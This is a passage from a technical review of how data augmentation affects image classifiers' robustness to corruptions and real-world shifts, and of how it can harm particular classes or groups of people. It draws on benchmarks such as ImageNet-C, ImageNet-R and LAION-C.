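| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
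| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average, 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Noise training looks more worthwhile here by average accuracy than by mean corruption error, which is measured relative to the ordinary network. It raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered mean corruption error only from 100 to 98. Mean corruption error gives more weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handled well, such as fog, where noise training nearly tripled the error rate. Adversarial training also raised average accuracy, but it raised mean corruption error to 108.

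Adversarial training did more damage on ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose accuracy was 5.8% under fog, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and 7.8% under reduced contrast, compared with 39.1%. A developer who adopts adversarial training for security could therefore make a vehicle's vision system much less reliable in fog.

But frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting this to help with fog, but accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a model can fairly easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies make up so much of a natural image. AutoAugment, which uses varied operations, did better.

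### A distance between alterations and corruptions

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) proposed a more general measure of similarity. It reports that networks trained on overlapping shifted copies of images improved under motion blur, although the augmentation policy contained no blur. Overlapping shifted copies look like a blurred picture.

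Their measure uses a network trained with only crops and mirror images. For an alteration $t$, they record the average change it causes in the network's last hidden layer, whose output for an image $x$ is $\hat f(x)$:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two alterations are similar if they change these internal features in similar ways, even if they change the pixels differently. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation policy and a corruption $c$ is then

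$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where $A$ is a set of 100,000 alterations drawn from the policy, and the average inside the formula runs over random versions of the corruption. Suppose there are only two features and the corruption changes them by (4, 3) on average. If three sampled alterations change them by (4, 2), (−5, 1) and (1, −3), the closest is (4, 2), so the distance is 1. The average of the three is (0, 0), which is 5 away from the corruption.

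Mintun and colleagues use the closest alteration because a few relevant examples seem to be enough. When they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

They then tested 512 augmentation policies, made from every combination of nine basic operations, on CIFAR-10-C. Error was generally lower when the distance was smaller. The rank correlation between the two (a measure of how well two orderings agree, where 1 is perfect) was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was 0.27 for brightness and about 0.3 for pixelation and JPEG compression, so the distance predicts error poorly for those three.

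In a second experiment, Mintun and colleagues varied the similarity directly, which gives better evidence of a cause. They drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix and trained networks on selected subsets. Training on only the alterations closest to the test corruptions raised accuracy by about 1 point over ordinary AugMix, and training on only the most distant lowered it by about 5 points. Adding unrelated alterations to a policy therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, provided that the policy still sometimes produces the relevant ones.

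### A test with dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should be smaller on corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, based mainly on image filters available online, and sampled 100,000 possible test sets of ten corruptions each. They considered only sets on which an ordinary network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. Within those sets, they measured the distance from each new corruption to the nearest one in ImageNet-C and kept the ten corruption types that contributed most to that distance. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

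The resulting set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves and distortions like those seen through rippling water. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50, in per cent. The last column gives each method's improvement over the baseline on the new set, divided by its improvement on the old one. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image.

| Method | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on old set (points) | Gain on new set (points) | Share of gain that survived |
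|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Repainted images and photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

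AugMix and Patch Gaussian looked equally good on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. The same difference appeared on a new version of CIFAR-10-C, where AugMix kept 11.1 of its 15.9 points and Patch Gaussian 3.3 of its 10. (The shares for adversarial noise training and DeepAugment are rougher because those models came from other groups, with different training settings.)

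Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no such pattern. One, for example, had errors of 44.5% on the old set and 41.1% on the new one. This makes it unlikely that the augmented models did worse on the new set simply because its corruptions are harder.

Even the surviving gains depend heavily on which corruptions the test includes. One of the ten corruptions, scattered dark pixels, still resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure may have failed for it. If that corruption and the checkerboards are excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of about 57%, almost the same as the baseline's 57.4%, and AugMix has an error of 54.3%. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the error by 31 points on one kind of wave pattern but by only about 2 points on inverse sparkles.

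*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness that consistently improves it. This holds for the averages in the table, where every method beat the baseline on both sets, but not for every corruption. Training on repainted images, for instance, raised the error under checkerboards from 49.4% to 52.8%.

### How to read a corruption score

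A developer can follow the rule against training on ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions and still train on something very similar. AugMix, for example, includes solarising, which resembles impulse noise, and posterising, which Rusak and colleagues found similar to JPEG compression. Speckle noise is one of the four extra corruptions provided for tuning, so the rule also allows training on it. Yet about three quarters of the speckle-trained network's gain on ImageNet-C came from the three noise types in the test.

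A score on ImageNet-C is therefore weaker evidence of general robustness when the training alterations look like the test corruptions. The score may still be what a developer needs if those corruptions will occur in use. A developer who expects grainy images at night has good reason to train on noise, but shouldn't present the resulting score as evidence of how well the system handles glare.

Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with the alterations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types and several augmentation methods use only about ten basic operations. They recommend using one group of corruptions to choose a policy and a dissimilar group for the final test. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to serve as that second group. Results for each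 corruption are also more useful than the average alone, because a large gain on noise can offset a large loss on fog.

### Large pretrained models

Training and test corruptions can overlap without deliberate augmentation when models are trained on images collected from the web. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large web collection, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it has seen such pictures before.

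Li and colleagues built a benchmark, LAION-C, from six distortions that are unlikely to be common online. The distortions rebuild the picture from small tiles of other images, shift its segments and colours like a digital glitch, break it into bent vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers, or alternate light and dark squares across it. Models again choose among 16 categories. The scores of the 58 vision models tested levelled off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but were lower on average and varied widely on LAION-C.

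Lower scores alone don't show that the new distortions are less familiar, because Li and colleagues made the strongest versions so severe that either people or a standard vision model could only guess. The Fréchet inception distance, which uses a neural network to measure how different two image collections are, gives more direct evidence. The distance from LAION images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

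Training on the exact test distortions still improves a large model's accuracy substantially. Li and colleagues took a vision model pretrained on two billion web images and trained it further on about 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy across the distortions rose from 57% to 88%. On images covered with stickers it rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, and on those broken into vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. Li and colleagues did this to check that the distorted images were still recognisable, and they ask developers who want to use LAION-C as a test not to train on it.

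Large models can also cope with distortions they have probably never seen. In the 2018 experiments, people were more robust than ordinary networks on most distortions. On LAION-C, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers in most conditions, although people still did better on the strongest vertical-line distortion. The models differed in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't show how much augmentation contributed.

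The further training also covered all six distortions at once, so we can't tell from it whether, for example, training on stickers would help with mosaics. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the earlier experiments on a large model, leaving out one distortion at a time. The systems tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, and newer ones may do better.

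## Do the gains hold under real-world changes?

Some of the gains hold. Methods that help with simulated blur also help with real blur in photographs, and augmentation can help a model trained on photographs to recognise drawings and toys. General-purpose methods have helped little when the country or camera viewpoint changed. Developers have had more success when they knew what would change and altered the training data to match, though the benefit still varied with the model and the data.

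### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on clean images is usually also more accurate on images from a new setting. A gain in the new setting may therefore show only that the model has improved in general. Effective robustness is accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's clean accuracy would predict. To measure it, the tester takes a group of ordinary models and fits a trend β, which gives the expected accuracy under the shift for each level of clean accuracy. For a model $f$,

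$$\text{effective robustness}=A_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose three ordinary models have clean accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, and score 46%, 52% and 58% on photographs from another country. Each extra point of clean accuracy goes with 1.2 extra points abroad. A developer now adds an augmentation to the middle model, which raises its clean accuracy to 77.5% and its accuracy abroad to 56%. Its accuracy abroad has risen by 4 points, but the trend predicts 55% for any model with 77.5% clean accuracy, so its effective robustness is only 1 point.

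With a different augmentation, the same model might reach 72% on clean images and 54% abroad. The trend predicts 48.4% abroad, so this model's effective robustness is 5.6 points. Users abroad would still get better results from the model that scores 56% there. Effective robustness helps explain where a gain came from, but it doesn't justify choosing the less accurate model.

### From simulated to real changes

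In *When robustness doesn't promote robustness*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) questioned whether gains on simulated corruptions carry over to natural shifts. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, they found that higher clean accuracy and pretraining on other data improved natural robustness, but methods such as augmentation did not improve it significantly. Taori and colleagues tested several natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, a new test set that some of them had collected earlier by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set.

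ImageNetV2 is not well suited to testing augmentation. Models lost 11 to 14% of their accuracy on it, but a later analysis estimated the loss at 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the set was built. The remaining shift is small and has no obvious visible cause, such as blur or a new camera, that a developer could imitate in training.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who also devised DeepAugment, therefore built four test collections in which they knew more about what had changed. For one, they searched the photo site Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and kept 1,000 pictures. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these pictures, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error. Their claim that the results are a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks is too strong, because blur accounts for only four of the 15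 corruptions in ImageNet-C and this experiment did not test real fog or snow.

Another collection, ImageNet-R, contains the paintings, toys and other renditions on which DeepAugment had done well. The table compares errors on ImageNet-R with errors on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. All the models are ResNet-50 except the larger ResNet-152.

| Model | Error on photographs (%) | Error on renditions (%) | Gap (points) |
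|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| Pretraining on ten times as much labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| Repainted images | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |

The combined model is about as accurate on photographs as the baseline, so clean accuracy can't explain its 10.7-point improvement on renditions. Nearly all of that gain is effective robustness, which is good evidence that augmentation can help with natural shifts. The evidence for AugMix alone is less clear, because its error on renditions is almost the same as that of ResNet-152, which had no extra augmentation but was more accurate on photographs.

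The last column shows why the gap between the two error rates is a poor substitute for effective robustness. Adversarial training has the smallest gap, but only because its error rate on photographs is much higher. Its error rate on renditions is also the highest.

### Shopfronts and clothes

The other two collections keep textures the same and change where or how the pictures were taken. For one of them, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to recognise 20 types of business from 200,000 Street View pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, all taken in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set changed either the year, the camera or the country.

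Older pictures and an older camera barely raised the baseline's error, from 27.2% on familiar pictures to between 27.7% and 28.6%, so augmentation had little to correct. But the error was 56.7% in France.

The clothing test used 48,000 training pictures and eight test sets that varied the size of the garments, how much of them was hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. A picture can show several garments, so the score is mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the garments in the picture above those that are absent. Lower is better in the shopfront columns and higher in the clothing columns.

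| Method | Shopfront error, familiar region (%) | Shopfront error, France (%) | Clothing score, familiar pictures | Clothing score, average of eight shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.2 | 56.7 | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 57.4 | 78.9 | 55.8 |
| Repainted images | 29.9 | 59.3 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 59.1 | 79.7 | 56.3 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 55.4 | 80.4 | 57.3 |

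DeepAugment made the model worse in both France and the familiar region. AugMix lowered the error in France by 1.3 points, but the error there was still about twice as high as in the familiar region. On pictures of clothes, every method improved the score under the shifts, but by less than on familiar pictures. The larger ResNet-152 did about as well as AugMix, so these gains look like general improvement.

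Hendrycks and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the shopfront results. Augmentation may mainly correct a reliance on texture, which was the problem with renditions, or existing methods may be too limited to imitate differences such as building style. The explanations are compatible, since rotations, colour changes and smears cannot make a Canadian pharmacy look like a French one, even in combination.

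### When the best method becomes the worst

Yoo and Yoon tested the same five augmentation methods on corruptions and on changes of visual style, and the methods ranked very differently on the two. For style, they used PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects as artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs. In the standard form of these tests, the model trains on all styles but one and then classifies pictures in the missing style. The accuracies are averages over three training runs of ResNet-50, while the ImageNet-C errors come from ResNet-18.

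| Method | ImageNet-C error (%) | PACS accuracy (%) | OfficeHome accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.4 | 79.8 | 68.2 |
| AugMix | 69.3 | 82.1 | 68.5 |
| RandAugment | 66.9 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| PixMix | 61.5 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| DeepAugment | 56.7 | 64.4 | 44.7 |
| StyleAug | 75.5 | 83.7 | 64.5 |

DeepAugment was the best method on ImageNet-C but by far the worst on both style tests. StyleAug was the worst on ImageNet-C but the best on PACS. A developer who chose a method by its ImageNet-C score would have lost 23.5 points on OfficeHome.

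StyleAug's repainting helps with PACS, which makes sense because the style changes there. But it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on OfficeHome, which also includes art and clip art. Perhaps colour and texture are more useful for telling household objects apart, so repainting removes information the model needs. Nobody has tested that explanation on these results.

DeepAugment's failure is harder to explain, because the same method had helped with the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R. Part of the reason may be that PACS and OfficeHome are far smaller than ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, and a network trained on fewer pictures may learn less from heavily distorted copies. The comparison gives accuracy only on the unfamiliar style, so it can't show whether the classifier transferred poorly or was worse on every style.

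The style tests are also evidence against the theory that augmented images close to the original make a model robust to shifts in general. Yoo and Yoon write that every method that produces such images beat the baseline in overall robustness, but one of those methods, PixMix, fell below the baseline on both style tests. AugMix was the only method that improved on the baseline in both, and it gained just 0.3 points on OfficeHome.

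### Targeted augmentation

If no general method works for every shift, a developer can design augmentations for a particular one. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studies this approach, called targeted augmentation, which varies what differs between sites and keeps what predicts the label.

In a hypothetical example, two wildlife cameras have each taken 100 pictures. One, on dry grassland, has photographed 80 zebras and 20 antelopes. The other, at the edge of a forest, has photographed 10 zebras and 90 antelopes. A model that ignores the animals and answers "zebra" for grass and "antelope" for trees will be right on 170 of the 200 pictures, or 85%. At a new grassland camera where only 20% of the animals are zebras, it will be right 20% of the time.

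The developer can cut out each animal and paste it onto a background chosen at random from either camera. On average, 45% of the animals on each background are then zebras and 55% are antelopes. The best guess from the background alone is always "antelope", which is right 55% of the time, so the model has to use the animal itself to do better.

If a species lives only in forests, random pasting can place it on grassland and teach the model to ignore habitat, which would have helped identify the species at new cameras too. The developer could paste animals only between cameras in similar habitats. This varies the lighting, the camera's height and the fence post in the corner, but preserves the link between species and habitat. Someone must therefore judge which differences between sites are irrelevant to identifying the species.

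An alteration that resembles the shift doesn't always help most with it. In the clothing test, Hendrycks and colleagues also tried Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from training images much as Cutout does, so it should help with garments that are largely hidden. It raised the score on those from 41.2 to 42.6, but training on repainted images, which doesn't hide any part of the image, raised it to 43.2.

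### Removing the background

Another way to make a model rely on the object is to delete everything else from the training pictures. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) compared this masking with ordinary training and with their own method, which leaves the pictures unchanged and adds a penalty to the loss whenever the background influences the prediction. Masking and the penalty both require an outline of the object in every training image, which they took from existing annotations or a segmentation model.

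In the Waterbirds test, every water bird in the training set appears by water and every land bird on land, and the shifted pictures swap the two. The ImageNet-BG test uses ImageNet objects with replaced backgrounds. Spawrious consists of AI-generated pictures of four dog breeds in settings that did not go with those breeds in training. These are accuracies for ResNet-50, in per cent:

| Test | Ordinary training | Background masked | Penalty on background |
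|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, familiar pairings | 98.7 | 91.2 | 94.4 |
| Waterbirds, swapped | 41.7 | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet | 82.9 | 80.2 | 81.9 |
| ImageNet-BG | 74.8 | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| Spawrious, hardest version | 81.5 | 78.5 | 87.5 |

A model trained normally on Waterbirds did worse than chance when the backgrounds were swapped. Masking raised its accuracy by 20 points, although results varied by several points between the three training runs. Masking lowered accuracy on ImageNet-BG and the hardest version of Spawrious, but it raised accuracy by about 1 point on both in a modified network with a finer internal map of the image.

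Setpal and Liu also estimated how much of each prediction came from the background. On Waterbirds, masking cut that share from 46% to 22%, but the share rose from 45% to 48% on Spawrious and from 32% to 33% on ImageNet-BG. The increases may have occurred because a model trained without backgrounds has no chance to learn to ignore them. Pasting objects onto varied backgrounds would provide that chance, but only a direct comparison could show whether it works better than masking.

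The penalty on background influence did better than masking in all five rows. It also lowered accuracy on the familiar pictures, where the background had been a useful clue, so developers who expect only familiar settings would lose a little accuracy with either method. All three shifted tests are partly artificial, which makes them weaker evidence about new places than photographs taken there would be.

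### Crop maps across countries

Tong and Wang (2025), in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, tested targeted augmentation on satellite data. They collected about 300,000 samples from eight countries. Each sample records the light reflected from a single point on the ground, measured repeatedly in ten wavelength bands over the growing season. The model classifies the crop as maize, soybeans, rice, wheat, sugarcane, cotton or something else.

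The same crop can look different in another country because farmers plant it earlier, it grows faster, or it covers the soil less densely. Tong and Wang used one alteration for each of these differences:

- Time shift moves the whole observation period earlier or later. Shifts of up to 30 days worked best.
- Time scale moves the start and end of the period separately, then divides it into the same number of intervals as before. The season looks stretched or compressed.
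- Magnitude warping multiplies the measurements by a factor that drifts smoothly around 1 over the season.

The warping factor at any moment is the same for all ten bands, so it changes their brightness but preserves the ratios between them. For example, a common measure of vegetation is near-infrared minus red reflectance, divided by their sum. For reflectances of 0.40 and 0.10, it is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. If both rise by 10%, it is 0.33/0.55, which is still 0.6.

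The table shows accuracy in countries from which the model had no training labels. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Trained in | Tested in | Without augmentation (%) | With augmentation (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Belgium | 97.7 | 98.2 | 0.5 |
| France | Netherlands | 95.9 | 96.2 | 0.3 |
| France | United Kingdom | 95.0 | 95.8 | 0.7 |
| France | China | 79.6 | 82.5 | 3.0 |
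| France | United States | 73.3 | 80.4 | 7.0 |
| France | Argentina | 70.9 | 77.0 | 6.1 |
| United States | France | 87.0 | 87.8 | 0.8 |
| United States | Australia | 86.7 | 88.5 | 1.7 |
| United States | Argentina | 74.2 | 74.8 | 0.7 |

Augmentation helped most when a model trained in France was used on another continent. Models had little room to improve between France and its neighbours. The American data already cover many climates and farming methods, which probably explains why augmentation helped US-trained models less. But those models still got about a quarter of the Argentine samples wrong, so the two countries must differ in more than the timing and brightness of their crops.

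Time shift alone provided 6.0 of the 7.0 points gained from France to the United States, and 4.7 of the 6.1 from France to Argentina. From the United States to Australia it provided only 0.6 of the 1.7 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

The developer's knowledge also shaped choices other than the augmentation. Tong and Wang moved the calendar by six months for the southern hemisphere before training, so the 30-day shifts had to cover only the remaining differences. They also chose a season from May to November because it gave the best balance of results across these same transfers, a comparison that a developer without labels from the new country couldn't make.

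Most of the eight countries are relatively rich, and their farmers rarely grow several crops together in one field. That practice is common in sub-Saharan Africa, where yields are often much lower and more bare soil shows between the plants. None of Tong and Wang's three alterations imitates a mixed field, and they expect transfer to be harder in the region, although it is among the places that most need crop maps.

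### Robots, and combining augmentations

Robot models face many shifts in conditions at once. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, studied two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Working entirely in simulation, they trained the models on ten tabletop tasks, then tested them on 1,662 altered versions with different textures, lighting, object layouts, camera positions or sensor noise.

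During practice, a component called the actor chooses the movements, and another called the critic estimates from the images how well the task is going. Training makes a movement more likely if the situation afterwards is better than the critic expected. For one step, this surprise is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate for the situation at step $t$, $r_t$ is any reward received, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts the future. Suppose there is no reward yet, γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The surprise is 0.99 × 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.093, so training encourages the movement. If the critic misjudges the later image and gives it 0.55, the surprise is about −0.056, and training discourages the same movement.

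Training collapsed when the actor received the altered images, and success on the altered tasks fell to between 0% and 4.3%. Grooten and Vanschoren suspect that altered images make the actor produce too many bad movements. When only the critic received them, training remained stable. The visual part of each model was frozen, so the critic could affect the movements only through its estimates. It is less clear why better estimates on clean practice images should help a robot cope with noisy images later.

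They tried two alterations on the critic. Overlay blends the camera image half and half with an unrelated photograph, much like mixup but without mixing labels. Shift moves the image by up to 10 pixels. The table shows average success on the altered tasks.

| Augmentation of the critic's images | π0.5 (%) | GR00T N1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| Overlay | 81.7 | 66.0 |
| Shift | 78.9 | 76.0 |
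| Overlay and shift | 75.9 | 69.0 |

For π0.5, each alteration helped, but using both was worse than using either alone. For GR00T N1.5, overlay brought no average gain, and adding it to shift removed most of shift's benefit. Grooten and Vanschoren think the combination disturbs the image too much. They could test this by combining weaker versions of both.

They advise developers to find the kind of change that hurts the model's performance most and choose an augmentation that resembles it. The results partly support this. Overlay, which changes the image's appearance, raised π0.5's success under sensor noise from 40.7% to 67.8%. Shift, which changes the framing, raised GR00T N1.5's success with moved cameras from 39.4% to 58.8%. But shift helped π0.5 slightly more with sensor noise (13.7 points) than with moved cameras (12.0 points), so resemblance is only a rough guide.

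Each figure in the table comes from a single training run. Testing the same trained model twice changed the average by 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 points for GR00T N1.5, but a second training run could differ by more. So the 3-point difference between shift alone and the combination on π0.5 is less certain than the collapse from altering the actor's images.

Combining augmentations sometimes works, as it did with DeepAugment and AugMix on ImageNet-R. But two augmentations that each help alone may not help together, so a developer needs to train and test a model with both.

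## Which classes and groups of people can augmentation harm?

Augmentation can harm a class whose altered images look like those of another class, even when it raises the model's average accuracy. On ImageNet, random crops lowered the measured accuracy of some classes by more than 20 percentage points, although ambiguous labels explain part of the drop. Augmentation can either help or harm groups of people. In one set of tests on celebrity faces, it mostly helped the group that the model had recognised worst.

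In a hypothetical example, a developer trains one model with mild crops and another with strong crops, then tests both on 100 photographs each of dogs, cars and wheels.

| Class | Correct with mild crops | Correct with strong crops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 82 | 90 | +8 |
| Car | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Wheel | 78 | 66 | −12 |
| Average | 80 | 82 | +2 |

A small crop of a car may contain only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the model learns to call some wheels cars. A developer who looks only at average accuracy will still choose strong crops.

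### Random crops on ImageNet

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) measured such effects with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They varied the smallest share of each training image that a random crop could keep, from 100% (no cropping) down to the usual 8%, and averaged the results of 20 trained models.

Smaller crops raised average accuracy, which was 77.14% at the 8% limit. But accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each drop amounts to about 11 images.

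Balestriero and colleagues also tested each of the 1,000 classes for evidence that cropping had failed to raise its accuracy. At 99% confidence, they found such evidence for 2.6% of classes with ResNet-50, 0.7% with a small vision transformer and none with ConvNeXt-Tiny, another newer network. Chance alone could produce this result for up to 1% of classes, so only the ResNet-50 figure clearly indicates a problem. The problem also occurs with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for which the ResNet-50 figure was 15.3%.

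One explanation is that the same crop can preserve the label for one class but not for another. When Balestriero and colleagues tested six existing networks on cropped images, some classes remained recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise once about half of it was gone.

A developer can also inherit the effect from someone else's augmentation. Balestriero and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet with different crop limits, froze them, and trained only a final layer to recognise 10,000 kinds of plants and animals. Cropping during the original training lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. This is a single striking case, but a developer who downloads a pretrained network would have no reason to look for it.

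### How much of the harm comes from the labels

In *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) re-examined the classes that augmentation harmed most, using better labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several objects or fits two class names equally well, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The better labels came from an earlier project in which people checked every plausible label for each validation image. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of these labels.

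Under the new labels, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 points to 1 for the 50 classes that had lost most under the original labels. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. Barn spiders were a poor example of harm, because the strongest crops gave the best accuracy on that class under the new labels.

However, the 1-point figure understates the remaining problem. Kirichenko and colleagues picked those 50 classes by their losses under the original labels, and some of the classes that lose most under the new labels are not among them. Accepting any plausible label can also hide a bias. If a picture shows both an academic gown and a mortarboard (the flat cap worn with it), "academic gown" is a correct label, but the model may also give that label to a picture that shows only the cap.

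Kirichenko and colleagues then sorted the confusions in the worst-affected classes into four types. They left out animals, whose labels are less reliable.

| Type of confusion | Example | Approximate share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of object | Frying pan and wok | 53 |
| Objects that often appear together | Academic gown and mortarboard | 21 |
| Two names for almost the same thing | Sunglass and sunglasses | 16 |
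| Unrelated objects | Bath towel and pillow | 10 |

Of the four types of class confusion, only confusion between two names for the same thing is clearly harmless. In the other three, strong crops make images from different classes look more alike, so the model trains on similar images with different labels. Confusions between unrelated objects, such as a towel and a pillow, are the smallest group but the most worrying, since a person would rarely make them.

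RandAugment and random colour changes also made related classes harder to tell apart, often ones that differ in colour or texture. Mixup increased some confusions between related classes in CIFAR-100.

### Changing the policy for some classes

Balestriero and colleagues tried to protect the classes that cropping harms by leaving them uncropped, but the model still got worse on those classes as the crops of all the other classes became stronger. They concluded that augmenting most classes is enough to bias the model on the rest.

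Kirichenko and colleagues give a more specific explanation, using the example of cars and wheels. If the developer stops cropping wheels but keeps cropping cars, the training set still contains close-ups of wheels labelled "car", and now has fewer labelled "wheel". The developer should therefore crop the cars less.

To find classes like "car", Kirichenko and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake at each crop limit $s$. False negatives, $FN$, are images of a class that the model fails to recognise, and false positives, $FP$, are images of other classes that it wrongly puts there. They picked the classes whose false positives had grown most under strong cropping and gave each class $l$ the limit with the fewest mistakes in total:

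$$s^*_l=\arg\min_s\big[FP_l(s)+FN_l(s)\big]$$

Suppose the car class has 20 false negatives and 4 false positives at a 60% limit, 13 and 7 at 30%, and 10 and 16 at 8%. The 30% limit produces the fewest total errors, 20 compared with 24 at 60% and 26 at 8%, so the developer would choose it for cars and keep 8% for most other classes.

The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy under the original labels, in per cent.

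| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% limit for every class | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| 60% limit for every class | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| No random crops for harmed classes | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Adjusted limit for 50 classes with growing false positives | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

Exempting the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by a further 11 points. The adjusted limits recovered 2.4 of the 5.2 points that these classes lose under strong cropping, and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on average. In a small vision transformer, changing the limit for ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

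The repair is therefore partial, and these figures may overstate it. Kirichenko and colleagues use ImageNet's validation images both to measure the mistakes that set the limits and to calculate the final accuracies, so the policy may fit those images too closely. Some of the gain may also come from pairs such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", where switching from one label to the other is no real improvement.

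### Groups of people

A model's accuracy can also differ between groups of people within one class. A face classifier may recognise most women but fail on older women. If such a group is small, the average hides even a large loss in accuracy for that group. Suppose a test includes 950 people from a majority group and 50 from a minority, and a model is right for 90% of each. If augmentation raises accuracy to 92% for the majority but lowers it to 70% for the minority, overall accuracy still rises from 90% to 90.9%.

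*Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube and colleagues, 2025) tested augmentation on a deliberately skewed set of celebrity photographs. The task was to classify each face as female or male. All 250 women in the training set were young and blond, and all 250 men were old and not blond. The test photographs covered all eight combinations of sex, age and hair colour, including the six missing from the training set.

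A small model, the student, learned to copy the output probabilities of a much larger model, the teacher. After training on the real photographs with very slight crops, the student had an average accuracy of 94.0%. The average fell to 86.9% when each of the eight groups counted equally, and accuracy on the worst group was 53.4%, barely better than guessing.

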